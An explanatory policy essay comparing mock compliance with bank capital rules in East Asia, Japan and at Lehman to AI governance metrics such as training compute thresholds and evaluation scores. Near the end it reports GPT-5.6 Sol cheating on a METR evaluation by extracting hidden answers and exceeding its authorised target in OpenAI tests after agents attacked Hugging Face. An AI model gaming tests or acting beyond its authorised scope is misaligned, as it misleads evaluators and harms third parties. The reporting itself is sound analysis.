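Banks can fall short of an agreed standard for several reasons. Parliament may reject the law. The government may pass it and then tell supervisors not to enforce it strictly, which economists call regulatory forbearance. The supervisory agency may lack trained staff or take bribes, and banks may simply break the rules. Outsiders often can't tell which of these has happened, and a government that owes the IMF money has an incentive to blame its supervisory agency.

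The IMF and the World Bank were supposed to expose such gaps by assessing countries against the standards. But countries could decline an assessment or keep the result private, and by February 2004 China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand had published no results. The two institutions also had reason to be discreet, because a public statement that a country's banks were short of capital could start a run and force the government to find money it didn't have.

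### Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand

*Governing finance* (Walter, 2008) found varying degrees of mock compliance with standards for banking supervision in Indonesia, for corporate governance in Thailand, and for both in Malaysia and South Korea. Families owned many of the region's companies, which made real compliance expensive for owners and politically difficult for governments.

According to Varga's master's thesis, *Financial Standardization in Comparative Perspective* (2009), which draws on Walter's book, South Korea complied more fully with the rules on classifying bad loans than any other East Asian country. The authorities also set banks an unofficial capital target of 10% by 2001, above the Basel minimum. But they tightened and loosened the capital rules to suit the economy, and did not penalise banks that fell short after Daewoo, one of the country's biggest conglomerates,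 collapsed. In August 1999, when HSBC wanted to apply international loan standards to a Korean bank it hoped to buy, the head of the financial regulator called the plan "irrational". Four months later the authorities imposed strict American-style rules on banks, and more problem loans came to light.

Compliance with Korea's rule on company boards was easy to measure, but the rule was easy to evade. From 2001 the stock exchange required large listed companies to fill at least half their board seats with independent directors. The companies did so, but their controlling families usually influenced who was chosen, and the new directors had often served at related firms. Surveys ranked Korea worst in Asia for how independent such directors were in practice.

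Malaysia turned down the IMF's help but ended up with similar policies. It already had a solid banking law from 1989, but some of its loans could go unpaid for six months before they counted as bad. Most of the region had adopted a three-month rule.

Walter's 2004 paper compares banks' official capital ratios with financial strength ratings from the credit rating agency Moody's. The ratings run from A to E and do not factor in a possible government rescue.

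| | Average official capital ratio, early 2002 | Moody's rating, March 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 27.4% | B |
| Indonesia | 19.3% | E |
| Hong Kong | 16.0% | C+ |
| Thailand | 13.1% | D– |
| Malaysia | 12.6% | D+ |
| United States | 12.4% | B |
| South Korea | 10.8% | D– |
| Japan | 10.5% | D– |

Indonesian banks reported much higher capital ratios than American banks but received the lowest possible rating. The comparison is rough because the ratings came a year after the ratios and cover more than capital. Still, a mismatch this large is hard to explain unless Indonesia's ratios overstated the losses its banks could absorb.

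The evidence on corporate governance is similar, though less precise. Carney (2011), in *Financial Regulatory Harmonization in East Asia*, argues that companies and officials generally feign compliance with the international rules. A report by Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, found that East Asian governments had tightened disclosure requirements, but compliance was uneven and enforcement agencies were short of resources.

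### Whether countries met the easily checked standards more fully

Walter tested his theory by comparing a standard that outsiders can check easily with one that they can't. The first is the IMF's Special Data Dissemination Standard, under which a country publishes specified economic statistics, and anyone can see on an IMF website whether a country meets it. The second is international accounting standards, which cost companies a good deal to follow. Even experts struggle to judge how far a country follows them.

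| End of 2003 | Met the data standard | Fully used international or US accounting standards |
|---|---|---|
| All countries with information | 29% | 30% |
| Emerging markets in a JP Morgan bond index | 58% | 29% |
| 18 countries with major banking crises in the past decade | 78% | 6% |
| 10 major East Asian economies | 80% | 0% |

These figures fit the theory, but they don't establish that visibility made the difference, because the data standard was also much cheaper for companies. A fair test would need a standard that is expensive to meet and easy to check, but Walter's grid, which sorts the standards by these two properties, contains none.

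The measurements have weaknesses too. The accounting column counts only full adoption, although half of the emerging markets already allowed or required some companies to use the foreign standards. The IMF could do little to check the accuracy of the statistics countries published. Thailand signed up to the data standard in September 1996, ten months before its currency collapsed.

In a World Bank survey, 90% of countries had adopted the 8% minimum capital ratio, a higher share than for any other standard Walter discusses. Yet he puts capital rules among the standards that are hard to monitor. The reported ratio is easy to read, but checking whether the capital is really there requires access to the bank's loan files.

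### Bad loans in Thailand

When a borrower stops paying, a bank has to classify the loan as bad and set money aside for the likely loss, which reduces its capital. A lenient definition of a bad loan therefore keeps the capital ratio up. After the crisis, a Thai bank could upgrade a loan from "doubtful" or "loss" as soon as the borrower agreed to a new repayment plan, and could treat it as healthy after three months of payments. American banks had to wait six months. In April 2000 Thailand relaxed the rule again and let banks count some restructured loans as healthy immediately. Many of these loans later turned bad again.

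DBS, a Singaporean bank, owned Thai Danu Bank, and Singapore's supervisor made DBS disclose how the Thai bank's loans would be classified under Singapore's rules. At the end of 2001, bad loans made up 5.8% of Thai Danu's lending under Thai rules and 27.7% under Singapore's. Thai Danu had positive net assets under Thai rules but was technically insolvent under Singapore's.

A simple calculation shows why the definition matters. Suppose a bank has loans of 100, all with a risk weight of 100%, and capital of 13 before setting anything aside for losses. It expects to lose half the value of its bad loans. If 5.8 of the loans are bad, it sets aside 2.9 and still has a capital ratio of about 10%. If 27.7 are bad, it must set aside 13.9, which is more than its capital.

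Thailand's central bank could have seen the problem, since it wrote the rules and supervised the banks. Investors could see it at Thai Danu only because DBS's annual report contained both figures. Another Thai bank with a Singaporean owner had a very similar gap. Thai-owned banks had no foreign parent to publish a second figure.

### Deferred tax assets in Japan

Japanese banks relied on a lenient definition of capital that included deferred tax assets. A company can usually deduct a loss from taxable profits in later years, and accountants record the future tax saving as a deferred tax asset. If a bank loses 10 and the tax rate is 40%, it can record an asset of 4. The asset is worth something only if the bank makes enough profit to owe tax, so it gives little protection to a bank that keeps losing money.

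Japan let banks count as capital the tax savings they expected over the next five years. US regulators allowed only one year's worth, up to 10% of Tier 1 capital. By 2003 these savings, recorded as deferred tax assets, made up more than half of the Tier 1 capital of Japan's major banks and all of it at two of the top seven, according to figures from the rating agency Fitch that Walter cites. If they made up half of the invented bank's capital of 5, the 10% cap would let it count only about 0.3 of that 2.5, and its capital ratio would fall from 9.6% to 5.3%.

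Supervisors knew about the banks' deferred tax assets, and Fitch could add them up from the banks' results. But Fitch thought that applying the American rule on these assets would probably have meant recapitalising, nationalising or closing most of Japan's important banks. In 2003 the auditors of Resona, a major bank, refused to accept the value it had put on its deferred tax assets. Its capital ratio collapsed, and the government had to rescue it. The Basel rules now make banks deduct deferred tax assets that arise from tax losses carried forward when they calculate Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1) capital.

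Walter thinks forbearance was in many ways justified in these circumstances, because a government can't close most of its banking system at once. Varga goes further and argues that full compliance wasn't crucial to growth in Korea and Malaysia. But Korea's leniency also let banks expand quickly into credit cards to rebuild their profits, and when the consumer credit boom ended, the banks had a new set of bad loans.

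### Lehman's quarter-end deals

Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank whose bankruptcy in September 2008 deepened the financial crisis, made its balance sheet look smaller at the end of the quarter. Like other banks, it borrowed through repurchase agreements, or repos, in which a bank hands over securities for cash and buys them back a few days later. Repos are in effect loans, so the securities normally stay on the borrower's books. In a deal called Repo 105, Lehman handed over securities worth at least 105% of the cash and recorded a sale. It used the cash to repay other debts just before the quarter ended, then borrowed again to buy the securities back.

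If the invented bank did this with its 20 of government bonds, it would receive about 19 in cash and use it to repay debt. Its total assets would fall from 100 to about 81, and its leverage ratio would rise from 5% to 6.2%. The ratio would return to 5% a few days later.

Lehman moved $38.6 billion off its balance sheet this way at the end of November 2007, $49.1 billion at the end of February 2008 and $50.4 billion at the end of May. In May it reported net leverage, roughly its assets, excluding low-risk ones, divided by its equity, of 12.1. Without the deals the figure would have been 13.9. No rule limited net leverage, but investors and rating agencies were watching it closely, and Lehman had told them it was cutting its debts.

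Lehman's finance staff knew that the bank was recording loans as sales, which took assets off its balance sheet. Its auditors, Ernst & Young, also knew, according to Anton Valukas, the examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court. Ernst & Young defended the accounts as consistent with American accounting rules. Investors could not have known, because the published accounts didn't mention the practice. Valukas reconstructed the missing assets from Lehman's internal records, and the court released his findings in March 2010, eighteen months after the bankruptcy. The Basel rules on leverage now require banks to treat such sales as loans.

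Leverage figures can also mislead without any such deals. Walter (2014), in *The political economy of post-crisis regulatory response*, cites American deposit insurance officials who calculated big banks' leverage ratios under two sets of accounting rules. At the end of 2013, Goldman Sachs's ratio was 7.7% under US rules and about 4.1% under international ones. Both figures were legitimate, but only the second could be properly compared with a European bank's ratio.

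### High ratios as a signal to investors

Mock compliance can't be the whole explanation, because some countries demand more capital than the Basel minimum. In 1999, 32 of the 98 countries in Walter's data required banks to hold more than 8%, and by 2010, 53 of 132 did. Hardly any set a lower minimum. This is surprising if one expects governments to compete for banking business by weakening their rules.

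Singapore and Hong Kong both required capital ratios of 12% after the Asian crisis. Walter interprets this as a signal to investors. If investors suspect that many official ratios in a region are inflated, a country with strong banks can set itself apart by requiring much more. The signal is credible if weak banks would find the requirement expensive to meet. Singapore's local banks complained that it reduced their returns compared with foreign competitors, which suggests it was a real burden. Singapore halved its Tier 1 minimum between 1998 and 2007, though it still required somewhat more than Basel did.

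Indonesia's 19.3% capital ratio looked like the same signal but meant something different. Walter found that high official requirements are most common in poorer countries, where bad loans are easier to hide. But a government may have an honest reason to require more capital if it can't afford to rescue its banks. Mongolia's regulators seem to use a high minimum to make up for weaknesses in banks that they lack the power to correct. If banks there overstate their capital by half, a 12% minimum means they actually hold at least 8%.

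### Basel rules adopted for reputation

Developing countries raise another difficulty for Walter's account, because many have adopted complex Basel rules that the IMF and World Bank advised them to take slowly. *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries* (Jones, 2020) covers eleven countries and regions and draws on interviews with more than 200 regulators, bankers and other experts. Concern about financial risk was rarely the main reason for adoption. Politicians wanted to attract foreign investors, large local banks wanted foreign regulators to let them expand abroad, and supervisors wanted to keep up with their peers. Three days after economic sanctions on Iran were lifted in January 2016, the governor of its central bank announced that he would adopt the latest standards.

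In 2015, of 45 low- and lower-middle-income countries, 19 had adopted none of the 22 components of the newer Basel standards, 21 had adopted one to nine, and five had adopted ten to thirteen. Jones and her colleagues measured what countries put into their rules, because it is much harder to find out how banks behave. They describe mock compliance as one of several outcomes and devote a chapter on Angola to it.

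By their account, many of these countries already required more capital than Basel did, so the new rules were a burden because they were complex. A supervisor with a small staff may adopt the rules sincerely but be unable to check whether banks follow them, so a gap between rules and behaviour does not necessarily show bad faith. Walter's theory allows for this, but an outsider could not distinguish it from deliberate forbearance.

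### What an examiner can recover

Banks can evade a required ratio, but only in certain ways. A bank that can't openly report a ratio of 5% has to change what counts as a bad loan, what counts as capital, or what it owns on the reporting date. Each change leaves a trace in loan files, tax calculations or trading records, and someone with access can recalculate the figure. DBS did this for Thai Danu, Resona's auditors for Resona, and Valukas for Lehman.

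An examiner can confirm that people with the title of independent director held half the seats on Korean boards, but no record shows how freely they would have voted against the families that chose them. Researchers had to ask people, and their answers can't be turned into a corrected percentage of independent directors.

How soon the banking figures were corrected depended on who had access to the underlying records. Thai Danu's owner had to publish a corrected figure every year, while Lehman's creditors got one only after the firm had failed. These are only the cases that came to light, so we can't tell from them how many inflated ratios nobody recalculated.

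## Training compute as a compliance metric

An examiner with access to a bank's loan files can recalculate its capital ratio. Among the figures AI developers could report, training compute comes closest to allowing the same kind of check. It is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. A developer that knows which chips it ran and for how long can work out the total, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States already use that total to define which developers their laws cover.

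### Two ways to estimate it

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers two formulas. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the AI Act on them. One formula starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the top speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the share of that speed the chips actually reached. The guidelines apply the formula to an unnamed language model that took 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's H100. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second, and the Commission assumes a utilisation of 50%:

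C = 370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 50% ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The other formula starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the values in the model that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens in the training run. For each token, the chips run the model forwards to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, and then backwards to work out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four.

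Meta has published the inputs for Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in July 2024 for anyone to download. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches Meta's figure. Meta also reported that the training took 30.84 million hours on H100 chips. With the Commission's 50% utilisation, the hardware formula gives 5.5 × 10^25, about 45% more. The two results agree only if the chips averaged about 35% of their top speed, which is plausible because chips in a large cluster spend time waiting for data from one another and recovering from faults. But an outsider without the parameter and token counts would have to guess the utilisation, and a reasonable guess could be wrong by nearly half.

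The choice of number format can cause a larger error. Chips calculate about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and the Commission counts operations in both formats equally, so an outsider who assumes the wrong format will be off by a factor of about two. The parameter formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, but many recent models use only some of theirs. For a model that has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion for each token, putting the full trillion into the formula overstates compute tenfold.

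### What developers have to count

The Commission's general rule is that developers count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Its examples show where it draws the line.

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| All operations that directly update the model's parameters, including later fine-tuning | Evaluations and other tests |
| Generating synthetic training data that isn't public, including the samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
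| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Training the parent model in distillation |
| | Failed experiments and exploratory research |
| | Training helper models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning |

Without the rule on merged models, a developer could train two models with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, average their parameters, and claim to be under the EU threshold of 10^25. The count also continues after release, so a model that starts below the threshold can cross it through later updates.

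Distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger parent, produces stranger results. Suppose a developer trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, one trillion of which were written by a parent the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Training the smaller model takes 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the parent's tokens took only forward passes, which add about 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 5.3 × 10^24. That total excludes the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the parent.

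Now suppose the parent wrote ten trillion tokens and the developer kept the best trillion. Writing all ten trillion took 8.1 × 10^24, so the total is 1.26 × 10^25, above the threshold. If the developer had put the synthetic text online for anyone to use, the guidelines, read literally, would exclude the compute used to write it, and the total would be 4.5 × 10^24. The Commission made this exception because developers may be unable to tell public synthetic text from other public text, but it makes the total depend on whether the text was published, which doesn't affect what the model can do.

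### What a 30% margin does

Developers may use any method they judge to be accurate within 30% of the estimate. If a developer estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, a range that includes the EU threshold. The same is true for any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. The Commission expects an estimate before the main training run starts, because companies reserve their chips well in advance. The notification gives the figure to two significant digits and explains the method. But a developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 doesn't have to notify the Commission. It should keep monitoring its total, but the Commission won't see the estimate unless it asks, so it is least likely to examine the doubtful cases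 just below the threshold.

A 30% margin of error would make a capital ratio unreliable as a compliance metric. The invented bank's true ratio could be anywhere from 6.7%, below the 8% minimum, to 12.5%, high enough to avoid limits on payouts. The margin matters less for training compute because the largest models are far above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B would still be well over it if the estimate of its training compute were 30% too high.

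### Thresholds in force and proposed

The 10^26 figure first appeared in American policy in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report training runs above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and states have since written the same figure into law. The table shows the main thresholds in late 2026.

| Rule | Status | Threshold | Compute counted | What crossing it triggers |
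|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | In force (Commission guidance) | Over 10^23 FLOP, and the model generates language, images or video | Operations that update the parameters | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU, systemic risk | In force | Over 10^25 FLOP | All compute that contributed to capabilities | Notification, evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
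| California, frontier developer | In force | Over 10^26 operations | Training and later fine-tuning | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| California, large frontier developer | In force | As above, plus yearly revenue over $500 million | As above | Also a published safety framework and regular risk summaries for the state |
| New York | From January 2027 | Over 10^26 operations | Training operations | Published safety plans, incident reports |
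| Anthropic's federal proposal | Proposed June 2026 | Over 10^25 FLOP, plus AI revenue over $500 million or AI research spending over $1 billion a year | "Training FLOP", with no counting rules | Tests, outside evaluators, risk reports every six months |
| OpenAI's federal proposal | Proposed June 2026 | Largely unspecified | Largely unspecified | Duties for developers, with federal law overriding state law |

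Illinois has a frontier AI law as well.

All of these are entry thresholds. A developer that reports 4 × 10^25 FLOP to the Commission has more duties than one at 4 × 10^24, but it hasn't complied any better or worse. No law in the table sets a maximum amount of compute, or an amount that shows a developer has been careful.

To rebut the EU's presumption of systemic risk, a developer has to show that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones or, exceptionally, that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides. Good safeguards aren't a valid argument, since the Commission regards them as a way to manage the risk and not as evidence that the model lacks it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

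The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that California's law applies as soon as a developer has started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, so a company can't avoid it by stopping the run early. California's definition is harder to change than the EU's. The European Commission can change its threshold by a delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law, but California legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition after opponents objected to the bill, according to an analysis for the State Assembly. They also raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold. This fits a pattern that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found in state bills up to June 2026, in which the strictest versions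 failed and those that mirrored industry practice became law.

Federal proposals are less settled. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's plan specified the override of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods and threshold definitions that the rest of the plan depends on. Anthropic's plan does include a number. Its earlier suggestions, in *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, used only financial thresholds, such as $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending. Any standalone bill would need 60 votes in the Senate, or 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a presidential veto, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*.

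### The case for compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's science service, gives four reasons to use training compute as a metric. Research on scaling shows that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models may do more damage if misused. The developer can estimate the figure before training begins and knows it before release, whereas it can only test a model that already exists. Third parties such as data centre operators could confirm the figure without seeing the developer's trade secrets. Compute is expensive, so a threshold concentrates the rules on well-funded companies and spares most university laboratories.

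They recommend a modest use for it, picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny. A regulator could tolerate a good deal of error here, because a model included by mistake would only create some paperwork for its developer. But the threshold would have to rise as training runs grow. An outside estimate published with the online essay *My picture of the present in AI* assumes that a leading company can devote about 200,000 H100 chips to one run, at 40% utilisation and in 8-bit arithmetic. Such a run would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 17 hours.

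### Why compute tracks risk less closely

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every year, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in 2024 would need 2.5 × 10^25 in 2026 and about 6 × 10^24 in 2028. It would drop out of California's definition almost at once and out of the EU's within four years, although it could do the same harm. Lowering the threshold over time would keep the model covered, but would also cover a growing number of ordinary models. It would also conflict with the advice to raise the threshold to follow the top 10 or 20, so a regulator has to decide whether it wants to find the leaders or the dangerous models.

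Erben and colleagues accept that the link between compute and capability has weakened. Capability gains used to come mainly from one large pre-training run, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text. Developers now get more of them from synthetic data, from training methods in which a model learns from its own attempts, and from run-time compute, which lets a model work longer on a question before it answers. Training compute does not include run-time compute, so a model's declared figure stays the same even if the model fails a hard problem in a minute but solves it when a user pays for ten hours of computing. They add that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier, which suggests that any fixed definition may not last long.

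Distillation is the clearest case in which training compute fails to track capability, because the student model inherits some of its parent's ability while the guidelines don't count the compute used to train the parent. The California Legislature anticipated part of this problem when it found that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic (2026) also notes that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

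California's law may already miss some capable models. Willison's AI blog quotes the academic Ethan Mollick, who says Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If some newer Anthropic models are also below 10^26 operations, the law doesn't require transparency reports for them, however capable they are. But Anthropic expected later models to be much bigger, and the estimate based on what a leading company's cluster could do puts Claude Mythos at about 10^27 operations.

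Anthropic's proposed training compute threshold of 10^25 operations would bring more models into scope, but the proposal's revenue and spending tests would exclude small companies, including one that had cheaply distilled a dangerous model. This is probably a sensible trade-off for the next few years, since the largest developers are likely to reach dangerous capabilities first. It will become less sensible as copying those capabilities gets cheaper.

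Some proposals would measure something other than training compute. CalMatters reported that the panel behind California's November 2026 recommendations wants developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. That figure would rise as AI systems took over more of the research, a risk that training compute doesn't measure. According to the blogger Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a fall would reflect better training methods as well as more compute. Neither metric would measure whether a developer's safeguards were good enough.

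### Who could check a declared figure

The Commission can demand information from a developer, and since August 2026 it can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives developers a reason to report training compute honestly, but the guidelines leave the estimate to the developer's "best judgement" and describe no routine audit of it. No regulator appears to have published a verified compute figure for any model.

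Erben and colleagues discuss several ways to check a declared compute figure. An auditor could compare the results of the two formulas, much as an analyst traces a bank's capital back to its accounts. Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP on the basis of parameters and tokens, and its invoices show that it rented 16,000 H100 chips for 60 days. At 35% utilisation, those chips could have performed 2.9 × 10^25 operations, about three times the declared figure. The developer might have used the rest for failed experiments, evaluations or serving customers, none of which counts towards the declared total, or it might have left out part of the training. The auditor would need the developer's internal records to find out, because the invoices only limit how much compute it could have used.

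Data centre operators see the power use and running time, so they could confirm the hardware inputs. This works best when the developer rents its chips from an independent company. Google, by contrast, trains its models in its own data centres. Whistleblowers are another possible source, and the California panel would extend legal protection to contractors, some of whom may know how long a run lasted.

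Outsiders have much less information. Anyone can recalculate the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B from Meta's figures. The newsletter *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* reports that Claude Opus 5 topped a widely used ranking of AI systems, but that Anthropic disclosed neither its parameter count nor its architecture. Outsiders therefore can't use the parameter formula to tell whether this leading model meets California's definition of a frontier model. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates how much compute the largest developers use and explains its approach in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Those totals cover research and customer use as well as training, so they can't confirm a single model's training compute.

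Finding an undeclared run is harder still. At 35% utilisation, about 3,700 H100 chips running for 90 days would reach 10^25 FLOP, and about 37,000 would reach 10^26. A regulator could plausibly track clusters of the larger size, but many more companies could assemble the smaller one. The lower threshold that Anthropic proposes would therefore be better at catching capable models but harder to enforce. Watching only the leading developers wouldn't be enough. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that five of the best-funded developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing capacity.

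### The five tests

1. **The same facts give the same number.** Training compute passes this test only roughly. Two careful developers can reach figures 30% apart for the same run and both follow the EU's guidelines. Two identical models can also have different totals if one developer published its synthetic data and the other didn't.
2. **It is scaled to size.** It fails. The figure is a total, and nobody divides it by anything. A capital ratio compares a bank's protection with its risks, whereas a compute figure has no term for protection.
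3. **An outsider can check it.** This is possible in principle and rare in practice. Anyone can recalculate the figure when a developer publishes its parameter and token counts, but most leading developers don't.
4. **It moves with the risk.** It does so loosely, and less each year. Better safeguards leave the figure unchanged or even increase it, since training a model to refuse dangerous requests updates its parameters and therefore counts.
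5. **A stated minimum or maximum has consequences.** There is a line, and crossing it has legal consequences, but they are the duties of a larger developer, much as a higher systemic-importance score gives BNP Paribas a larger buffer to fill.

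## Evaluation scores as a compliance metric

An evaluation score is a model's result on a defined set of tasks under stated conditions. Scores look like a more promising basis for a safety rule than training compute, because they concern the abilities that worry regulators. A law could forbid the release of any model that scores above 50% on a hacking test unless the developer adds certain safeguards. Such a law would work only if a model got about the same score no matter who tested it.

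### What goes into a score

Besides the model, a score depends on the tasks, the harness (the software that gives the model its tools, memory and prompts), the number of attempts, the spending limit and the rule for marking answers. Results from 2026 show how much each of these matters.

The choice of tasks alone can determine whether a model complies with a score limit. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which models write attacks on software. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, published by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38%, in a set called FrontierCyber. Astra would therefore exceed the hypothetical 50% limit on one hacking test and stay under it on the other.

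The effect of the harness is clearest on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. Models score higher the fewer moves they need compared with human players. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, tried Astra under two harnesses. Its Standard harness is the same for every developer's model, and the model has to write down anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to keep their hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

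| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's best score was 62.7% under the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% under the Provider Adapter, at about $19,000. Even with no reasoning effort, Astra scored far higher under the Provider Adapter than it did at maximum effort under the Standard harness.

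An earlier experiment helps explain the gap. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. The model therefore kept having to work out the game again. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from the higher figure, but the explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize now publishes results under both harnesses.

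ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the fairest way to compare developers, while OpenAI recommends the settings it uses in its own products. For a safety rule, the higher of the two scores is probably more useful, because people who want to misuse a model will use whatever software gets the most out of it. Banks also publish CET1 ratios with and without the output floor, but regulators have decided which one counts for compliance.

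The number of attempts matters whenever a model succeeds only some of the time. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 30%, a tester who made one attempt would have a 70% chance of recording a failure, while an attacker who made ten would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

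UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on each of its narrow cyber tasks, which test single hacking skills, compared with up to 100 million on the simulated network. It says in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this low limit understates what models can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within the limit, and the sixth on every attempt without it. UK AISI keeps the limit because models otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate their time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes at a given success rate. Scores under the limit are useful for comparing models but are a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

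The marking rule had the largest effect in an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026). METR tried to measure the length of software tasks that the model completes half the time, but the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR treated the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
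| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It usually counts a stolen answer as a failure, which makes sense because the model hasn't done the task. But stealing the answer can take considerable skill, and a regulator worried about hacking would want to know about it. The choice of marking rule changed METR's result by a factor of at least 24, far more than the choice of loan rules changed Thai Danu Bank's bad-loan figure.

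### How much of a score is chance

Two testers who agree on all of these choices will still get somewhat different scores, because a model's answers vary between runs and a test contains only a sample of the tasks it stands for. If a model solves a share p of n independent tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) ÷ n )

For a score of 60%, this gives:

| Number of tasks | Margin | Range |
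|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 points | 46% to 74% |
| 200 | 7 points | 53% to 67% |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 57% to 63% |
| 9,200 | 1 point | 59% to 61% |

Halving the margin of error on a score takes four times as many tasks. The margin for a comparison between two models is wider. If two models score about 60% on separate sets of 50 tasks, the gap between them has to exceed 19 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Press reports often rank models on much smaller gaps. UK AISI found that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of its expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap that the news site The Decoder rightly described as within the margin of error.

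Rare failures are harder to measure. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model stays within its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. A fall that large is unlikely to be chance, but a score of zero doesn't prove the true rate is zero. A model that never fails in 100 runs could still have a failure rate of up to about 3%, and one that never fails in 1,000 runs could have a rate of up to about 0.3%. The test also covers only the kind of failure OpenAI already knew about.

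More runs would be fairly cheap. On UK AISI's simulated network, a full run of Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so 40 runs would cost about $3,400. More tasks are expensive, because experts have to write them and other experts have to be timed on them. UK AISI has only six tasks that would take a human eight hours or more, and few human timings for them. Running each of the six a thousand times would show precisely how well a model does on them, but not whether they are typical of long hacking tasks. Banks face a similar shortage of data when they rate governments.

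### Faulty tests and leaked answers

More tasks help only if the tasks are sound. OpenAI audited two popular coding tests in which each task is a real problem from an open-source software project, and the model must write a fix that passes hidden checks. For the first test, SWE-bench Verified, experts had reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks in 2024 and kept 500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examined 138 of those 500, chosen because one of its models had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 16% of the whole test. In one task, the checks required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix with another name failed. A model that wrote only correct fixes but couldn't guess such hidden requirements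 would have scored at most about 84%, and the best published score was 80.9%.

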